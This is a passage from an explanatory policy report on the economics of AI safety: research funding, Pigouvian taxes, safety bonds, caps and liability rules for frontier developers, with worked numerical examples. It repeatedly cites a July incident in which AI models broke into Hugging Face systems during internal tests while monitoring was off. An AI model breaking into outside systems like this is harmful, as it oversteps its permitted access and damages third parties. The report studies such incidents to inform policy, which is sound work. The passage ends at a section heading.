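| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | First 60 projects; no similar round likely in 2026 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million (about $80 million) | Mid-2024 to late 2027 |
| Extra money for the UK AI Security Institute | £120 million (about $160 million) | New in October 2026 |
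| Coefficient Giving's research call | About $40 million | Closed in April 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | Supporting the nonprofit in September 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | Up to $160 million | $52 million is conditional |

The amounts in the table total about $510 million, spread over several years. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. That is about ten times the table's total, and developers' spending has grown a lot since then.

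The comparison leaves out what the companies spend on their own safety research, which may well exceed everything in the table. Safety research also doesn't need to cost as much as building the models. Resolution, for instance, plans no large training runs. But research that needs experiments on the newest models will be hard to do on budgets of this size without help from the developers.

Safety research may get more money if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the July incident, relies on Coefficient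 Giving's money. A fall in AI share prices could cut the budget for such work just when companies are under pressure to spend less on safety themselves.

### Does support add research or replace it?

A company that receives money for safety research can spend less of its own. If it had planned to spend $50 million and receives a $30 million public grant, it might cut its own contribution to $20 million, in which case the grant would fund no additional research.

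Studies of research subsidies in other fields often find that the subsidies increase research, at least at small companies. *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö, Martin and colleagues, 2016) examined a 2008 change in British tax rules that opened the government's more generous research relief to larger companies by raising the asset limit from €43 million to €86 million. The study compared companies whose assets had been just below the new limit before the change with companies just above it. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so the difference in what they did afterwards was probably due to the relief.

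A study of British tax relief for business research estimated that each 1% fall in the after-tax price of research raised the amount companies did by about 2.6%. A 1% rise would have left the companies' own spending unchanged, so this estimate implies that they spent more of their own money. They also took out more patents. The study estimated that British business research would have been about 10% lower from 2006 to 2011 without the tax relief.

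Frontier developers may respond much less. The study suggests the effect was large because smaller companies had trouble raising money, and frontier developers can raise billions. Suppose a 1% fall in the price of safety research led a developer to do only 0.5% more of it. A 20% credit would then increase the developer's research from $100 million to roughly $110 million. The credit would cost the government $22 million, of which $10 million would pay for new research and $12 million would replace the developer's own money.

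Grants show a similar pattern. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared companies that narrowly won or narrowly missed research grants from the US Department of Energy. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and the effect was stronger for companies that were short of money. A later grant of $1 million did much less. This favours funding universities, nonprofits and new companies, as the Alignment Project mostly does, because they have few other ways to pay for the work and so a grant has less private money to replace.

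Even then, some of the money may only raise salaries. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that US government research spending raised scientists' pay, and that studies ignoring this could overstate the benefits by 30% to 50%. The problem could be worse in AI safety, where experienced researchers are scarce. Resolution pays well above academic and nonprofit rates. If it hires someone who was already doing good safety work at a university, the gain is only how much more their work contributes to safety in the new job. Over time, though, higher pay should attract people from other fields.

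The best-known test of an advance purchase commitment involved vaccines. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying poor countries pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a major cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers received $7 a dose at first, in return for promising to supply later doses at no more than $3.50. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that companies developed three vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

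A study of a commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries had no control group, so it used rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, as a comparison. Use of the pneumococcal vaccine in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years faster than use of the rotavirus vaccine did. But two of the three pneumococcal vaccines were already in late development when the scheme began, so the study is better evidence that a guaranteed buyer gets companies to build factories and supply a product than that it gets them to invent one. For AI safety, this suggests that purchase commitments would be most useful for methods that already work in a laboratory but that nobody has turned into a dependable product.

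### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some safety research also helps developers build more capable models. One Alignment Project grant supports work by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford on making the outcome of AI training easier to predict and steer. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Stanford work will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. If the change works, a developer could use it to build a more capable model sooner, even if the developer didn't care about safety.

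Research in other fields is often used for something other than its original purpose. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, traced grants from the US National Institutes of Health to later patents. Each additional $10 million in grants led to two or three more patents by private companies, about half of them for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. Unexpected uses are a benefit in medicine, but a funder of AI research may regret some of them.

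A method that works exactly as intended can also lead developers to take on more risk. In the invented example, the measure cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%. Suppose the developer then trusts its model with more important tasks, such as running a power grid, so that a disaster would cost $250 billion instead of $50 billion. Expected harm returns to $500 million:

$$0.002 \times \$250\text{ billion} = \$500\text{ million}.$$

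Society may still gain from having the model run the grid, but it no longer gets the reduction in harm that it paid for. Governments often want this wider use. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it argued that solving alignment would remove a major barrier to adopting AI.

Funders can respond by choosing projects with few commercial uses, such as tests for dangerous behaviour. They can also argue that developers already spend so much on capabilities that an average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 is unlikely to speed up that work much. This argument holds only if safety research is more neglected than capabilities research, because otherwise the grant would make just as little difference to safety. Long-term theory that no product needs yet seems likely to be more neglected, but this is less likely for research on making models follow instructions reliably, which customers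 already pay for.

Developers are most willing to adopt safety methods that also improve their products, so funders who avoid all research with commercial uses would exclude the methods most likely to be adopted. A method with no other benefit may be published but never used.

### The cost of using a method

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI already had monitoring software that might have given an early warning, but was not running it on those tests. More research on monitoring would not, by itself, have led OpenAI to use it. The Safeguarded AI programme has faced a similar problem on a larger scale. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against mathematical guarantees. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme has turned to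 making software and infrastructure more resilient.

Suppose a government pays for all the research behind the safety measure and publishes the results for free. The invented developer still has to spend $200 million to apply the measure to its own model, for example on engineers and extra testing. If it bears none of the harm, it still skips the measure.

A subsidy for using the measure would change the choice. For a developer that expects to bear a share $s$ of any harm, the subsidy has to be more than

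$$\$200\text{ million} - s \times \$400\text{ million}.$$

If using the measure also delays the release and gives $300 million of sales to a rival, as in the earlier race example, the subsidy has to cover that loss as well:

| Share of harm the developer bears | Saving from the measure | Subsidy needed, without a rival | Subsidy needed, with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 million | $500 million |
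| 25% | $100 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| 50% | $200 million | Any amount | $300 million |
| 100% | $400 million | None | $100 million |

The subsidy moves money from taxpayers to the developer, so most of it is not a loss to society. But raising taxes has a cost, because people change their behaviour to avoid paying. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, a $200 million subsidy costs society $60 million and reduces the measure's net benefit from $200 million to $140 million. If the developer has a rival, the $500 million subsidy costs society $150 million and leaves a net benefit of $50 million.

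A 20% tax credit would not be enough for most developers in this example. It lowers the price of the measure to $160 million, which is worth paying only for a developer that bears more than 40% of the harm. The government would also have to check that the developer had used the measure, since a company could claim the credit and leave the monitoring off. A subsidy for precautions also does not address the risk from a model that is too dangerous to release even with them.

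Research can still change a developer's decision if it makes precautions cheaper. A developer that bears 30% of the harm saves $120 million by using the measure, which is less than the original price. If publicly funded research cut that price to $100 million, the developer would buy the measure without further subsidy. A developer that bears none of the harm would not buy it even at $1 million, unless it also helped sell the product. Paying for research is therefore more likely to change what developers do if they already expect to pay for some of the harm.

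## Could AI risk be taxed in advance?

A tax can make a developer pay in advance for the risk it creates. The economist Arthur Pigou introduced the idea in 1920, using factory smoke as one of his examples. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that an activity causes to other people or, when the harm is uncertain, the expected harm.

### Charging for expected harm

The hypothetical developer would owe $500 million if it released its model without the safety measure and $100 million if it released the model with it.

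| Choice | Earnings minus cost of the measure | Tax | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release without the measure | $1,000 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Release with the measure | $800 million | $100 million | $700 million |

The developer now keeps an amount equal to the net gain to society in every row. It spends $200 million on the measure because doing so cuts its tax by $400 million. The tax would also stop a release that isn't worth the risk, which a subsidy for precautions can't do. In the earlier case of a 3% risk that no measure could reduce, the tax would be more than the model earns.

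For this to work, the tax must be lower if the developer takes the measure. Under a flat tax of $500 million, the developer would keep $500 million without the measure and $300 million with it, so it would skip the measure.

A flat tax can also stop useful activity. Baumol and Oates (1971) describe a factory that causes 50 cents of damage per unit of output, but would cause only 20 cents if it fitted smoke controls and made other sensible changes. The right tax is 20 cents per unit, and a tax of 50 cents would make the factory cut its output too far. Similarly, society gains $150 million if a model that would earn $450 million is released with the measure, but a flat tax of $500 million would keep the model off the market.

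Unlike damages, a tax paid in advance doesn't depend on anyone tracing an accident to its source, and the government collects it while the developer still has the money. But it doesn't solve the race problem, because in the earlier example with a rival, the measure would still cost the developer more than it saved in tax.

### Estimating the harm

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability suits AI better than a tax, while the opposite is true of carbon emissions. We know roughly how much another ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk, but can hardly ever trace a particular harm to a particular emission. Weil expects the reverse with AI, where it is hard to say how much any one company decision adds to the risk, but often possible to trace an accident to the system that caused it.

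Some errors in the estimate matter more than others. Suppose the tax office estimates a 1.5% chance of disaster without the measure and 0.7% with it. Both figures are too high, but the measure still saves $400 million in tax, so the developer buys it. If the office puts the chances at 0.5% and 0.2%, the measure saves only $150 million and the developer doesn't buy it. The developer will buy the measure only if the office estimates that it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points.

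A real developer makes many such decisions. OpenAI, for example, chose to run the July tests without its monitoring software. A tax office would have had to price that choice in June, but OpenAI did not estimate how much warning the software would have given until after the break-in. Weil accepts that every way of reducing AI risk involves some estimate of its size, but points out that a court makes its estimate after a system has failed, when more evidence is available.

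### Taxing something easier to measure

Governments could tax something they can count instead of risk itself. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists as options data-centre electricity, carbon emissions and the number of computing operations a company uses. But developers would cut whatever the government taxes, and that may not reduce the risk.

A tax on computing power would discourage large training runs, which could reduce risk if larger models are more dangerous. But developers would also look for ways to train the same model with less computing, which would make it no safer. The tax would also make safety testing and monitoring more expensive, because they use computing power too. If computing accounts for half the cost of a $200 million safety measure, a 20% tax raises the total to $220 million.

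A token tax falls on the small chunks of text that a model produces for customers. Korinek and Lockwood proposed one in 2025, mainly to raise revenue. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it would not cover most of the work of training models. It also would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an internal test with no customers.

A tax on revenue or profit gives a developer little reason to reduce any particular harm. If the invented developer paid 20% of its profit in tax, it would keep $800 million without the measure and $640 million with it. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that taxes on unusually high profits do not price particular harms, but they still think such taxes may suit the risks of large models because the companies that gain most would pay them.

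One remedy is to give safer developers a discount. A tax of $500 million on large models, with $400 million off for any developer that takes the measure, would have the same effect as the Pigouvian tax. Faivre and Cen discuss discounts for models that do well on safety benchmarks, and warn that companies might learn to score well without reducing the risk. The government would also have to decide which precautions earn a discount, which would take much of the same knowledge as requiring them.

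### Sharing the gains

Most of the American proposals that Faivre and Cen describe have aims other than taxing risk. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. A company would owe this tax no matter how careful it was afterwards. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, paid for by technology companies, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax on data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in the United States.

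Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also treats tax mainly as a way to share gains. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he suggests taxing relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax to pay for income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. To reduce catastrophic risk, he proposes mandatory testing and a government power to block releases.

A tax meant to reduce risk works only if companies change their behaviour, so it needs a different design from a tax meant to share gains, which works best if they change their behaviour as little as possible.

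Even if a tax doesn't change a developer's incentives, it can reduce risk by paying for oversight. In the 2026 financial year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The hypothetical developer's $100 million tax would cover that ten times over. Taxes also have a political advantage in the United States, because the Senate can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while most other bills can need 60 votes.

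### A deposit instead of a tax

With a safety bond, a developer deposits money before it releases a model and gets it back if no harm follows within a set time. The government doesn't have to estimate the probability of harm, because the risk of losing the deposit gives the developer a reason to consider it. The money is also available if harm occurs.

The difficulty is the size of the deposit. The measure cuts the chance of losing it by 0.8 percentage points, so the developer gains from the measure only if

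$$0.008 \times \text{deposit} > \$200\text{ million},$$

which means a deposit of more than $25 billion. Suppose the developer's investors want a return of 10% a year and the deposit earns 4%. Tying up $25 billion then costs $1.5 billion a year, more than the model earns, so the developer would not release it at all. A deposit of $5 billion would cost $300 million a year and still not persuade the developer to buy the measure.

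Bonds work better for smaller and more likely harms. If a $20 million precaution cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 10% to 2%, a $500 million bond would make the precaution worth buying. The bond would cost $30 million a year to hold.

A bond does not cover harm that appears after the government returns the money, harm that nobody traces to the model, or the part of a disaster that exceeds the deposit. It also does not cover harm that occurs before the model is released, such as the Hugging Face incident.

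Weil similarly proposes that, before deploying a potentially dangerous model, a developer would have to buy insurance or show that it has enough spare capital to pay for the potential harm. The developer could keep that capital invested, which should cost less than a cash deposit, but bad investments could leave less for the victims.

### Taxes or caps

A government can limit the quantity of a harmful activity instead of setting a price on it. If it knew all the costs and benefits, it could get the same result either way. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which does better when the government is unsure what compliance will cost.

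Suppose a regulator wants a factory to cut its pollution by about 10 tons. The regulator expects the tenth ton to cost $100 to remove, with each ton costing $10 more than the one before. The true cost is equally likely to be $20 a ton higher or lower. Removing the tenth ton also brings $100 of benefit. Under a cap, the factory removes 10 tons whatever the cost. Under a tax of $100 a ton, it removes 8 tons if costs are high and 12 if they are low.

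The average advantage of the tax over the cap is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 B''}{2C''^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''} = \frac{\sigma^2(B''+C'')}{2C''^2}.$$

Here $C''$ is how much the cost of removing a ton rises with each further ton, and $B''$ is the change in the benefit, which is negative because each further ton helps less. The uncertainty about cost, $\sigma^2$, is $20^2 = 400$. If the benefit falls by only $2 with each ton, the tax is better by

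$$\frac{400 \times (-2+10)}{2 \times 10^2} = \$16.$$

If the benefit falls by $30 with each ton, the result is −$40 and the cap is better. Harm then rises steeply when the factory removes too little, so letting the quantity vary is dangerous. Weitzman gives the example of a river that a little more pollution would make unfit for swimming.

Steep compliance costs favour the tax, because a cap could force the factory to spend a lot for little benefit. But if costs are very steep, the factory removes almost the same amount under a tax as under a cap, so the tax's advantage shrinks. With the $2 benefit slope, raising the cost slope from $10 to $100 reduces that advantage from $16 to about $2.

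Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in the formula because it hurts both tools equally, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

*Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) explains that economists using this approach strongly favour a tax on carbon, because a few years of emissions add little to the carbon already in the air, so the harm from each extra ton barely changes over that time. It also notes that the best combination of a tax and quantity limits does at least as well as either alone.

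The formula is hard to apply to AI without knowing either slope, or even which quantity to put in it. The 1974 paper's practical point against taxing pollution from an open-pit mine is easier to apply. Measuring how much pollution seeps out is difficult, but checking whether the mine uses the right equipment is fairly simple. Checking whether an AI developer has switched on its monitoring should likewise be easier than measuring the expected harm.

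### Taxing or delaying AI across the economy

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might be harmful. Each sector can switch to the new technology, which improves faster than the old one. If a disaster reveals that the technology is harmful, some sectors won't be able to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so society does best to start with the least dangerous sectors and expand gradually.

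In the paper's example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower with faster growth here because a more capable technology also does more damage. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits.

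Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax on using the technology that corrects this in a given sector is

$$\tau = \mu\lambda\eta\,\frac{\delta-\gamma}{\rho-g}\,Q.$$

The first three terms are the chance that a disaster will ever come ($\mu$), the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming ($\lambda$), and the chance that the sector cannot switch back ($\eta$). $Q$ is the sector's output with the new technology. The damage is $\delta$ times $Q$, and companies bear a share $\gamma$ of it. Dividing by the discount rate $\rho$ minus the growth rate $g$ adds up the damage over all future years.

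Take a sector where the damage would be four times output and companies would bear half of it. With the paper's other numbers and growth of 2.6%, the tax is

$$0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 \times \frac{4-2}{0.04-0.026} \approx 0.71,$$

or 71% of the sector's output. With growth of 3.8%, it is 500%, which amounts to a ban. A regulator that misjudged growth by about one percentage point would therefore set a tax seven times too high or too low.

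A single tax across sectors is often not enough, because the companies that bear the least damage themselves still adopt AI first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Delaying use in the most harmful sectors can correct the order of adoption, and a delay combined with a tax works better than either alone.

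The case for waiting depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger just as fast whether or not it uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, and can stop if it proves harmful, faster adoption may be better.

### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the regulator and the companies agree about the probability of disaster. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that the developer expects less harm than the regulator does, and that the regulator cannot see what the developer believes.

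In that case, charging for harm after it happens works poorly. Suppose the hypothetical developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, but thought the chance of disaster was 0.3% without the measure and 0.06% with it. It would expect the measure to save only $120 million and would not spend $200 million on it.

A tax in advance avoids this problem in the invented example, since the bill is $500 million or $100 million whatever the developer believes. But in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer can first test its product on a limited number of users, and there its optimism matters again. The best number of test users is

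$$\kappa\left(\frac{\alpha\Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

up to a maximum of $\kappa$, the number that guarantees a useful result. $N$ is the population, $\alpha$ describes how the chance of learning something grows with the size of the test, and $\Lambda$ is the expected later gain per person divided by the expected loss from each test user now. For a population of 100 million, with $\kappa$ at 1 million, $\alpha$ at one half and $\Lambda$ at 0.004, the best test has 40,000 users. A developer that thinks $\Lambda$ is twice as high would want 160,000.

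To correct this exactly, the tax would have to depend on each developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate leaves some tests too large and others too small. The regulator does better to limit the test to 40,000 users and then use the results to decide on a wider release. This finding applies to taxes with a fixed rate per user. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit would work as well, but it would effectively be a limit itself.

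Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right about the risk, the limit is too strict and makes society worse off. The model also assumes that the harm from a test grows with the number of users, but OpenAI's July test caused harm without any outside users.

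## How does liability make developers more careful?

A developer that causes an accident may have to pay compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses. How strongly this encourages care depends partly on what victims have to prove.

### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is the default rule in the United States, so victims have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their harm. Courts usually treat breaking a safety law or ignoring industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Obeying every regulation is usually not a complete defence.

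Under strict liability, victims only need to show that the developer's activity caused their harm. For example, in many places a tiger's owner has to pay for any injuries it causes, whatever precautions the owner took (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*).

Product liability requires victims to prove that a defect in a product caused their harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict liability and negligence that varies between states, though people often call it strict. If a single item left the factory with a fault, the maker generally pays however careful it was. If the whole design was unsafe, victims in many states have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to proving negligence. It is also unclear whether an AI model is a product. The few American courts to consider software have mostly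 decided that it isn't one, unless it was part of a physical product.

### The Learned Hand test

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, ruling on a barge that had broken loose, gave a formula for reasonable care. A person should take a precaution if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $L$ is the size of the possible loss and $P$ is how much the precaution reduces the chance of that loss. The invented developer's measure costs $200 million and prevents $400 million of expected harm, so the developer is negligent if it releases the model without it.

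Suppose that the developer could pay $50 billion in damages and that victims could always trace the harm to it. On average, it would keep:

| Choice | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release without the measure | $1,000 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Release with the measure | $800 million | $800 million | $700 million |

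The developer does best by taking the measure under both negligence and strict liability. Negligence gives it a slightly stronger incentive, because a careful developer avoids the whole $500 million in expected damages, whereas under strict liability it still expects to pay $100 million. If victims could recover only 45% of their losses, the measure would save the developer $225 million under negligence but only $180 million under strict liability, which is less than the measure costs.

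That advantage disappears if the court doesn't know about the measure or misjudges its cost. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a building firm with an old crane. Under strict liability, the firm might replace the crane because it would pay for any accident. Under negligence, it might keep the old one because victims would struggle to prove that it clearly needed a newer one. Many of an AI developer's precautions, such as passing warnings between teams, are at least as hard for a court to judge. Companies may also take pointless precautions in case a court wrongly finds them negligent.

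### How much of the activity to undertake

Even a court that judged every precaution correctly would leave another problem, which Shavell (1980) set out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. The harm from driving depends on how carefully people drive, but also on how many miles they drive. In the model, $x$ is the level of care and $y$ the amount of activity. Society's net gain is

$$W = a(x,y) - y\,l(x),$$

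where $a$ is the benefit to the person doing the activity, after the cost of care, and $l(x)$ is the expected harm to others from each unit of activity. A strictly liable person pays for all the harm, so their own gain is the same expression, and they choose the best level of both care and activity. Under negligence, anyone who meets the required standard of care, $\bar{x}$, pays no damages. Their gain is just $a(\bar{x},y)$, and they do too much because the harm no longer costs them anything.

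Suppose the hypothetical developer could release four specialised versions of its model, which would earn $1 billion, $600 million, $250 million and $100 million. Each version needs its own $200 million safety measure and would still leave $100 million of expected harm, so society gains only from versions that earn more than $300 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the measure and the harm, so it releases only the first two. Under negligence, it doesn't pay for the remaining harm if it has taken the measure, so it also releases the third, which adds $50 million to its profit and $100 million to the expected harm.

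The difference is larger for the model with a 3% risk that no measure could reduce. The developer isn't negligent, because it had no reasonable precaution to take. It therefore releases the model and earns $1 billion, even though the expected loss to other people is $1.5 billion. Victims could in theory argue that releasing the model at all was negligent, but courts rarely hear claims against a whole activity. For frontier AI, the decision to build or release a model may well matter more than any single precaution.

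A court could partly compensate by requiring more care than is otherwise worthwhile, which would make the activity less attractive. Combining negligence liability with a tax on the activity would work better. In the example with four versions, a $100 million tax on each release would stop the third.

When victims can also reduce the risk, strict liability gives them less reason to be careful if they expect full compensation. Shavell proves that no liability rule of this kind can give both sides the right incentives, since each would have to bear the whole loss. Courts can reduce or refuse damages to careless victims, but only for carelessness they can detect. Shavell thinks the problem is small when people risk injury, which they want to avoid anyway, but concedes that this argument is weaker for property damage. Cyberattacks mostly damage property, so strict liability could make online services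 less careful about their own security.

### Looking for new safety methods

Weil claims that only strict liability rewards developers for looking for new safety methods, because reasonable care requires only well-established ones. Suppose that after taking the measure, the developer in the example could spend $10 million on research with a one in two chance of halving the remaining risk. The research would prevent $25 million of harm on average, so a strictly liable developer would pay for it. Under negligence, the developer already owes nothing once it has taken the measure, so the research would not save it any money. If the new method were expensive to use, discovering it could leave the developer worse off, because a court might then expect the developer to use it.

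Negligence law can require more care than is customary in an industry. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although hardly any of their competitors carried them. But the radios already existed. Negligence law can push companies to adopt existing methods, while strict liability also gives them a reason to invent new ones.

### What weakens deterrence

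All of these rules require victims to prove causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone who loses a bank login to a thief may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. If victims could trace less than half of the harm, a developer would skip the measure even under strict liability.

Under negligence, victims also have to show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the accident. The measure would prevent 80% of disasters, so they could usually show this. But suppose a cheaper precaution cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.6%. It would prevent $200 million of expected harm but only 40% of disasters. Unless evidence from the particular accident suggested that the precaution would have prevented it, victims would probably lose, so the developer could skip the precaution with little risk of liability.

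Several companies may also share responsibility, as when one trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds it into a product. If a court divided the damages equally between the hypothetical developer and one other company, the measure would save the developer exactly what it cost, so the developer would gain nothing financially by adopting it. Porcaro suggests joint and several liability for the company hosting a model and the user running it, which would let victims collect the full amount from either. This makes compensation more likely, but it doesn't ensure that the company best able to prevent the harm pays.

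Holding one party liable for more harm can also make another less careful. Helland and colleagues found that when drug manufacturers faced more liability, doctors faced less and prescribed more drugs. A hospital that expected an AI developer to pay for every mistake might likewise check the model's advice less closely.

Holding developers liable is harder still when a third party deliberately misuses their AI. American courts tend not to hold a company liable for misuse it could not have foreseen. AI companies have publicly warned about misuse, which makes it difficult for them to call it unforeseeable but also gives them a reason to say less about it. Even when misuse is foreseeable, courts may not hold developers liable, because some have protected gun manufacturers in such cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI as they do over guns.

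Developers can use contracts to limit their liability to customers, but not to strangers. Whether this weakens safety depends on what the customers know. In Shavell's example, if diners knew the risk of food poisoning at each restaurant, they would avoid the dirty ones, and liability would add nothing. If they knew only the average risk, a restaurant that became cleaner couldn't charge more for it, so none would have a reason to improve. Shavell concludes that when customers know only the average risk, courts should not let sellers argue that they accepted it. Most buyers of AI services are probably in that position, because they can't compare the hidden risks of different models.

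Openly released models combine several of these problems, since a developer can't recall the copies or see who changes them. Courts also typically refuse to apply strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control. Weil thinks Meta could still plausibly be liable if it released a model openly and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. But Meta would not be liable if Chinese companies caught up by learning from the model, and pressure from them made OpenAI less careful and led to an accident at OpenAI. Weil says open models may therefore need direct regulation.

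Lawsuits are also slow, and most end in a settlement that gives other companies little guidance. Some harms, such as election interference, are hard to value in money when setting damages. And no company can pay out more than it has, which limits deterrence for the largest disasters.

### Is advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and create a significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

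Porcaro argues that advanced AI fits this description because it is getting better at breaking into computer systems and no safeguard is perfect. Strict liability would also spare juries from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months. Only a few companies build frontier models, which helps meet the second condition.

The July break-in supports this argument less than it seems to. OpenAI had left its monitoring off, so ordinary care might have stopped the attack, and the doctrine is meant for dangers that remain despite such care. Porcaro also acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data or financial losses, and courts are reluctant to extend it to new activities.

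Courts might also decide that AI is common. There are few airlines and gas suppliers, but courts usually apply negligence to them because their operations are so widespread. More than a billion people use AI, so a court would probably call it common if it looked at use, but might not if it looked at the training of frontier models.

Shavell would drop the condition that strict liability applies only to uncommon activities. If strict liability makes one blasting company safer, it should do the same for each of a hundred, and dangerous activities cause more harm when they are common. Shavell found no other country with such a condition and traces it to a 1938 summary of American law, where it seems to have been invented. The argument assumes that the effect of liability on one company doesn't depend on the others. That is reasonable for blasting but less so in an AI race, where a company that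 slows down may lose its market to a rival.

### Evidence from other industries

The clearest evidence that liability can reduce innovation comes from medical implants. Large chemical companies such as DuPont supplied plastics to implant makers, though implants were a small part of their business. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product, and patients sued DuPont instead. Fearing similar lawsuits, many other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers.

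*When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants, which had their own safety scandals. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for the other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, so a shortage of materials was probably an important cause. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they did not help design or make the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

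Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at no less than $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer failures. They expect AI to be vulnerable to the same problem. Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells one general product to many industries, and it might stop serving hospitals if they brought in little revenue and many lawsuits.

Lawsuits against the makers themselves had a narrower effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company facing major litigation over one type of device was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. The litigation lasted seven years on average, and applications recovered from around the second year after it ended. The researchers found no fall in applications for other types of device or in patenting.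 Part of the delay may have been tactical, because victims can use a safer redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. Devices introduced during and after the litigation appeared safer, because injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of their reported problems, but the study had no data on how many patients used each device.

More direct evidence on safety comes from Argentina, where employers with accident insurance were exempt from most civil lawsuits by injured workers until the Supreme Court struck down the exemption in 2004. In *When Justice Meets Safety*, González, Szyszko and Jouliá (2026) compared accidents at work with commuting accidents, which employers can do little to prevent, from four years before the ruling to four years after it. Accidents at work fell by 16% to 27% of their earlier average, relative to commuting accidents.

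Some of that fall may reflect employers hiding accidents to avoid lawsuits. Fewer reports of accidents at work would make the fall look larger than it was, although González and colleagues argue that hidden accidents would make their estimate too low. Workers did have to report an accident to get treatment and compensation, which limits how much employers could hide.

American studies disagree about whether liability improves safety. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that hospital care generally became less safe after five states limited damages for harms such as pain and suffering in medical cases. But Rubin and Shepherd (2007) found that several kinds of limit on liability were associated with fewer accidental deaths, perhaps because medicines and safety equipment became cheaper. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability may add little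 to the safety of many products that regulation already covers. Their argument seems less likely to apply when frontier AI harms strangers, who can't protect themselves by choosing another supplier.

### Would strict liability stop useful AI?

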